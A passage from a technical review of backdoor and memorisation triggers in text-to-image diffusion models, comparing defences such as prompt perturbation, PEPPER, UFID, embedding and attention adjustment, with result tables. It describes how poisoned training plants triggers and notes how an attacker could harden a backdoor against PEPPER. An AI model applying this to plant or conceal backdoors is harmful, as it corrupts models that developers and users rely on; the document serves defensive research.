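With full relabelling, the first kind of change reduced the success rate for "flower" from 100 to as low as 5.21 per cent, depending on the budget. On BLIP-2, a model that connects an image encoder to a language model, success on the fashion task fell from 99.4 to 16.0 per cent for the first 10 results. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the photograph task, so the direction of the change mattered. The changes are needed only during training, and users' pictures are not altered.

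#### Can a developer remove it?

Five more passes through clean training data cut the success rate for "flower" from 100 to about 10 per cent. When the attacker had used picture changes that strengthen the backdoor, the rate stayed above 60 per cent. Backdoors made with the less noticeable settings may also be easier to remove, but Zhang and colleagues did not report the same test for the weakened version.

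They also tested a filter that looks for training texts that don't match their target pictures, but it could not separate poisoned examples from clean ones. That test paired the word "tank" with a matching target picture, which made the poisoned examples harder to detect than pairing "flower" with Hello Kitty would have. A developer could instead group the training examples by word and count the different target pictures for each. This should reveal that, after full relabelling, all 116 examples with "flower" have the same target.

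## Can changing the prompt stop a trigger from working?

When a detector flags a prompt, the user gets no picture. A defender can instead alter every prompt before the model processes it, to try to break any trigger in it. The defender doesn't need access to the model's weights or have to decide which prompts are suspicious.

The prompt has to change enough to stop the trigger from working, but little enough that the model still draws what the user asked for. In "a cat on a sofa brindlewop", deleting the nonsense word achieves both. But the defender doesn't know which word is the trigger, so the changes can't target it. The defence also alters every ordinary prompt, which means 999,900 of them in the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 triggers.

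### Small changes to every prompt

*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* describes four kinds of change, made before the prompt reaches the text encoder:

- **Lookalike replacement** turns foreign lookalike characters into English letters.
- **Synonym replacement** swaps words for others with similar word vectors.
- **Partial translation** puts some words into another language, so "white cat" becomes "white gato".
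- **Random character edits** delete, insert or swap characters, so "beautiful car" becomes "beautful car".

The table shows the results for three attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after the changes.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two lookalikes of "o" | 100%, 0% | 41.4, 31.3 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100%, 0% | 38.0, 31.1 |
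| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 100%, 0% | 41.9, 31.1 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99%, 28% | 28.9, 22.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100%, 30% | 38.7, 26.1 |

The Rickrolling result is unsurprising, because the trigger is a lookalike character, which the first step removes. The Textual Inversion result is more informative. The attack had tied "beautiful car" to pictures of chow chow dogs, but the misspelled prompt "a photo of beautful car" produced a car again.

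FID fell in every test, and the study takes this as a sign that the damage to meaning was acceptable. But FID doesn't measure whether the pictures still matched what users asked for. A CLIPScore against the original prompts would have been a better check.

The team also chose different settings for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. For "latte coffee", they altered every word and set no limit on the change in meaning, yet more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The published settings use synonyms only for "mignneko" and never use translation, so the results are mainly evidence for replacing lookalikes and adding random typos.

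#### Two views of why it works

The study offers one explanation for attacks that change text embeddings and another for VillanDiffusion, which leaves the text encoder alone.

The first comes from a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, in which Textual Inversion moved the trigger phrase but not its original neighbours. A small change to the trigger therefore returns the prompt to a part of the space that the attack hasn't altered. Such a map shows roughly which embeddings are neighbours, but doesn't reliably show how far apart they are.

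The study compared VillanDiffusion's cross-attention maps before and after the prompt was changed. With the intact trigger, the other tokens' maps came to resemble the trigger's, as T2IShield predicts, but after the change they no longer did. The same happened with Rickrolling but not with Textual Inversion, where each token's attention stayed in the right region even when the attack worked. These maps are single examples, and they don't explain why 28 to 30 per cent of VillanDiffusion attacks still worked after the change.

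### PEPPER: different words for the same picture

The same team (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later argued in *PEPPER* that staying close to the original wording can be a mistake, because a backdoor can also corrupt words near the trigger in the embedding space. In their example, an attack that makes "beautiful cat" produce a zebra does the same to "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat).

PEPPER therefore has a language model, GPT-4.1, replace words with descriptions that differ in meaning but refer to something that looks the same. For example, "latte" can become "beige beverage". GPT-4.1 also lengthens the prompt with small details. "A photo of beautiful car" became a description of "a stunning metallic chariot" with glossy paint, parked on a city street.

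Chew and colleagues compared PEPPER with simpler prompt changes against the EvilEdit attack, using the trigger "mb pen" in short prompts. They used CLIP and GPT-4o separately to check whether the attacker's target appeared in the images.

| Change to the prompt | Success rate (CLIP, GPT-4o) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100% | 12.1 |
| Synonyms, at three strengths | 100%, 100% | 22.0–48.6 |
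| Simple paraphrase | 100%, 99% | 11.2 |
| The team's earlier method | 63%, 32% | 85.1 |
| PEPPER | 1%, 0% | 38.0 |

At full strength, synonym replacement raised FID more than PEPPER did and still didn't stop the attack. Corrupted neighbours could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that "Mb" stayed in the prompt because it has no obvious synonym. The zebra example is better evidence for corrupted neighbours, but it is only one case.

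#### How much of the effect comes from longer prompts?

PEPPER's second idea is that adding words to a prompt reduces the attention the trigger receives. If every token got an equal share, a trigger token would get 20 per cent of the attention in a five-token prompt and 5 per cent in a twenty-token prompt. This is only a rough guide, because Stable Diffusion pads all prompts to the same length and attention isn't shared equally.

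The next table shows success rates judged by CLIP, without and with PEPPER. The short prompts were "a photo of" plus the trigger, and the long ones were photo captions.

| Attack and trigger | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, two lookalikes | 100%, 0% | 50–67%, 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100%, 0% | 30%, 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 100%, 1% | 21%, 0% |
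| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100%, 32% | 2%, 3% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100%, 1% | 0%, 1% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56%, 0% | 43%, 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 100%, 10% | 50%, 17% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97%, 100% | 100%, 81% |

EvilEdit hardly ever worked in long prompts even without PEPPER, so the low attack success rates there aren't evidence that PEPPER works. The short prompts are a better test, and PEPPER did well on most of them, but it clearly failed on "latte coffee". One published rewrite turned it into "a cup of creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which still describes a milky coffee.

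PEPPER also raised FID, from 23.4 to 31.8 for long prompts with Rickrolling. Chew and colleagues attribute most of the increase for short prompts to changes in style, but some rewrites changed the content. GPT-4.1 treated the rare string "sks" as the name of a rifle and described a collection of sporting rifles. The published rewrite of a caption about a person lying on a bed mentions a wooden workstation and a cat but no person or bed.

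Combining PEPPER with UFID, which compares pictures from several variants of a prompt, helped against the trigger "latte coffee", since UFID is good at catching attacks that replace the whole picture. Chew and colleagues report that this combination reduced every attack success rate for short prompts to zero, which is true of the rates measured with GPT-4o. When measured with CLIP, the rate was still 30 per cent for "beautiful cat" and 12 per cent for VillanDiffusion's "[V]".

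#### Do close synonyms help or not?

The two studies seem to disagree about the words around a trigger, possibly because each is right about different attacks. Textual Inversion learns a new embedding for one phrase, so nearby phrases can keep their meaning. EvilEdit changes the matrices that process all embeddings, so phrases near the trigger are likely to change with it. VillanDiffusion trains the image network to react to certain embeddings, and the network may also react to other embeddings that are close enough.

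If this account is right, small changes should stop Textual Inversion more easily than EvilEdit. The results so far fit this. Random typos stopped Textual Inversion completely, while EvilEdit still succeeded 32 to 63 per cent of the time against the team's earlier method. But neither study tested synonyms on Textual Inversion. A direct test would measure how often phrases at increasing distances from a trigger activate each kind of backdoor. It would also show how much a defender has to change the prompt.

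### What if the meaning is the trigger?

Both defences assume that the trigger can be changed without changing the request. This is easy to do when the trigger is an invisible character, but SemBD's trigger is a whole scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The backdoor also responds to new paraphrases of that scene, so simple paraphrasing would not stop it.

PEPPER might do better, because it looks for wording with a more distant embedding. "A sleek feline pursues a bright winged insect across a grassy enclosure" describes the same scene, but its embedding may lie outside the region that SemBD altered. Neither study tested a trigger of this kind. An attacker could run likely prompts through PEPPER and add the rewritten versions to the paraphrases used to plant the backdoor.

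Removing the butterfly from the prompt would be more reliable, since SemBD rarely activates without it, but the picture would then lack the butterfly the user asked for.

IBA's trigger is a sentence structure. It should be much easier to break, because one extra word is enough and PEPPER makes prompts longer. Replacing words with synonyms would leave the trigger in place.

### Which tokens make a model copy a picture?

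A defender who knows which tokens activate the trigger can change less of the prompt. Wen and colleagues found a way to identify these tokens for memorised triggers, which make a model reproduce a training image.

Their method uses the text-conditional noise prediction, the difference between the noise estimates with the prompt and with an empty prompt:

L(e) = ‖ε(x, e) − ε(x, ∅)‖

Here e is the prompt's embedding and the other symbols are as before. A large L means that the text pushes every starting noise towards the same picture, as happens with a memorised prompt.

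Averaging L over the first 10 steps of one generation detected 94 per cent of 500 memorised prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and took under two seconds. An older method that generates 16 pictures and compares them detected 52 per cent and took about 40 seconds.

To find the tokens, Wen and colleagues calculate a gradient for each token's vector eᵢ:

score of token i = average over the steps of ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

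The score estimates how much L could change if that token's vector moved slightly. Suppose two tokens score 9 and 7 and the others score below 1. Moving the first token's vector by 0.1 could lower L by about 0.9, while moving a low-scoring token's vector by the same amount would lower it by less than 0.1.

In Wen and colleagues' examples, changing the two highest-scoring tokens largely stopped the copying. Larger changes elsewhere in the prompt did not, even renaming a play or removing an artist's name. If the two tokens produce most of L, rewriting the other words barely weakens the push towards the training image. The responsible tokens can be symbols or unimportant-looking words, which a person would be unlikely to pick.

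The evidence for the two-token change is a few example pictures, with no success rate. Like HotFlip's estimates, the score is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a word is a large change. CLIP also passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a high score for one token may partly reflect the words before it.

#### What happens in cross-attention

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, provide more systematic evidence that a few tokens are responsible. They hid tokens from the image network one by one, starting with those that received the least attention, and compared the results with the original picture. With memorised prompts, the picture hardly changed even after they had hidden 60 per cent of the tokens, but it changed quickly once they had hidden more than 90 per cent.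 With ordinary prompts, it began to change much earlier.

They also found that in ordinary prompts the start marker gets more than 80 per cent of the attention. It contains no information about the prompt, so the model normally needs only a small share of its attention for the words. In memorised prompts, much of this attention moves to the trigger tokens. Ren and colleagues measure the shift with entropy:

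E = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is the average share of attention for token i. Entropy is low when one token gets nearly everything. For example, shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent for the start marker and two words give an entropy of 0.39, while shares of 30, 60 and 10 per cent give 0.90. Memorised prompts therefore have higher entropy late in the process, although their attention concentrates on the trigger tokens.

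Which tokens attract the attention depends on the kind of memorisation:

- **Matching:** one prompt reproduces the training image that it originally captioned. Attention goes more to the end marker and the padding after it, which summarise the whole prompt.
- **Retrieval:** a prompt reproduces training images that belonged to other captions. Attention goes more to words that several captions share.
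- **Template:** a group of prompts reproduces the same layout with different colours or styles. Here too, attention goes more to the shared words.

This suggests that changing a word outside the shared template is unlikely to stop a template copy. In a matching copy, the summary tokens may matter more than any one word.

One of Ren and colleagues' detectors needs only the attention in a single layer at the first step. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it caught 98 per cent of memorised prompts at a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. A later study, *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that an attention-entropy detector caught only 62 to 70 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The stricter rate explains part of the gap. The ordinary prompts also differed. Ren and colleagues used only prompts written by ChatGPT, while Huang and colleagues included photo captions and prompts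 from a gallery of generated art.

### How much fidelity does it cost to avoid a copy?

Avoiding a copy is easy if the picture no longer has to match the prompt. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, therefore measured both. They collected 3,000 prompts that trigger memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1 and compared several ways of preventing the copies:

- **Random tokens:** add meaningless tokens to the prompt.
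- **Embedding adjustment:** Wen and colleagues' method, which leaves the typed prompt alone and changes its embedding until L at the first step falls below a target.
- **Attention adjustment:** Ren and colleagues' method, which hides the end marker and padding from the image network and can also increase the start marker's share of attention.

Hong and colleagues generated 10 pictures for each prompt. The table shows how similar the closest picture was to the training image, as measured by a network trained to detect copies, and the share of pictures with a similarity above 0.5. Fit is the CLIPScore, here not multiplied by 100.

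| Method | Similarity of the closest picture | Pictures above 0.5 | Fit to memorised prompts | Fit to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 45.1% | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| 1 random token | 0.497 | 26.5% | 0.269 | 0.316 |
| 4 random tokens | 0.282 | 9.4% | 0.264 | 0.306 |
| 6 random tokens | 0.228 | 5.6% | 0.258 | 0.299 |
| Embedding adjustment, target 3 | 0.181 | 1.5% | 0.264 | 0.321 |
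| Embedding adjustment, target 2 | 0.096 | 0.1% | 0.242 | 0.321 |
| Attention adjustment, weakest | 0.289 | 8.3% | 0.263 | 0.316 |
| Attention adjustment, strongest | 0.275 | 5.0% | 0.254 | 0.304 |

The fairest comparison is between settings with about the same fit. At a fit of 0.263 to 0.264, embedding adjustment left 1.5 per cent of pictures above the threshold, compared with 8.3 per cent for attention adjustment and 9.4 per cent for random tokens. Removing nearly all the copies reduced the fit much further, to 0.242.

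Random tokens and attention adjustment also made pictures from ordinary prompts match those prompts less closely. Embedding adjustment did not, probably because L is already below the target for most ordinary prompts, so the method does not change them.

Ren and colleagues reported that similarity fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3, with an improved FID. MemBench confirms most of this fall but also shows the loss of fit, which FID can't measure. It also suggests that hiding the end marker and padding causes most of the fall. The weakest setting does only this and had a similarity of 0.289, which giving the start marker more attention lowered only to 0.275.

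Hong and colleagues also used the same prompts to search the web for pictures. The pictures they found had a fit to the prompt of 0.310 and a similarity to the training image of only 0.088, so a picture can match these prompts well without copying the training image. It is uncertain whether Stable Diffusion could do as well, because its fit was only 0.273 before anyone tried to prevent copying.

#### Correcting the picture as it forms

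Changing the prompt or its embedding at the start of generation may not be enough. Huang and colleagues show examples where the picture first moved away from the training image, then drifted back in later steps. Their method leaves the prompt unchanged and corrects the partly formed picture at any step where it starts to behave abnormally.

They noticed that memorised prompts often produce visibly broken images with Stable Diffusion's default scheduler, the procedure that turns noise estimates into the next version of the image. Guidance multiplies the already large text-conditional noise, so the image changes too much in one step. The default scheduler reuses estimates from earlier steps, which makes the error grow.

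For the forming image z, the size of the change at each step is

‖δ(t)‖ = ‖z(t) − z(t + 1)‖

where t counts down as generation proceeds. Huang and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this size for 50 ordinary prompts. Values outside μ ± γσ count as abnormal, with γ = 3 as an example. Depending on how severe the deviation is, the method rescales the image, the change or both back towards the normal range.

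A theorem in the paper states that ordinary prompts stay within this range at every step with high probability. The proof shows that the chance of a prompt leaving the range during T steps is at most 2T exp(−γ²/2). With 50 steps and γ = 3, this bound is 1.1, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from its tests.

In those tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of the pictures from 500 memorised prompts exceeded a similarity of 0.5. The correction also had the lowest FID of the methods compared and added about 0.01 seconds per picture. With one picture per prompt, zero in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 per cent.

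Huang and colleagues ranked the older methods differently from MemBench. In their tests, embedding adjustment left many copies, while random tokens and attention adjustment removed more but worsened FID. The studies used different prompts and settings, so settling the order would require comparing the methods on the same prompts at the same level of fit.

Another approach changes the model once and leaves prompts unchanged. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, found that different groups of memorised prompts strongly activate mostly the same weights, which make up less than 1 per cent of those examined. They propose setting these weights to zero. Finding the weights requires a sample of prompts known to be memorised.

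### How alike are planted and memorised triggers?

Whether a trigger was planted or memorised, a few tokens can outweigh the rest of the prompt, and changing them can restore a normal picture. Some of the signals used to detect the two kinds are also similar. Backdoor Sentinel looks for planted triggers by comparing the change in the noise at each step with the mean and spread for ordinary prompts. To find memorised triggers, Huang and colleagues do almost the same with the image as it forms. An alarm from either detector may therefore not show which kind of trigger caused it.

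The similarity is strongest for attacks such as VillanDiffusion, which produce one fixed picture regardless of the starting noise. It is weaker for EvilEdit, which replaces one object and lets the rest of the picture vary.

Changing the prompt can also remove something the user wants, depending on the trigger. A planted trigger such as "mignneko" adds nothing to the request, so removing it does no harm. But the tokens behind a memorised picture may name what the user wants to see. Someone who asks for a painting of the Great Wave off Kanagawa, one of Wen and colleagues' examples, wants a picture that resembles a famous image. Some planted triggers, including SemBD's and common words such as "red", can also be part of what the user is asking for.

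Defenders also know more about memorised triggers than about planted ones. They can tune a method on thousands of known examples, and can compare a suspicious picture with the training image or search for it on the web. With a planted trigger they usually have no examples, and the target picture may not exist anywhere else. An attacker can also prepare for the defence by training the backdoor on reworded prompts, as SemBD does.
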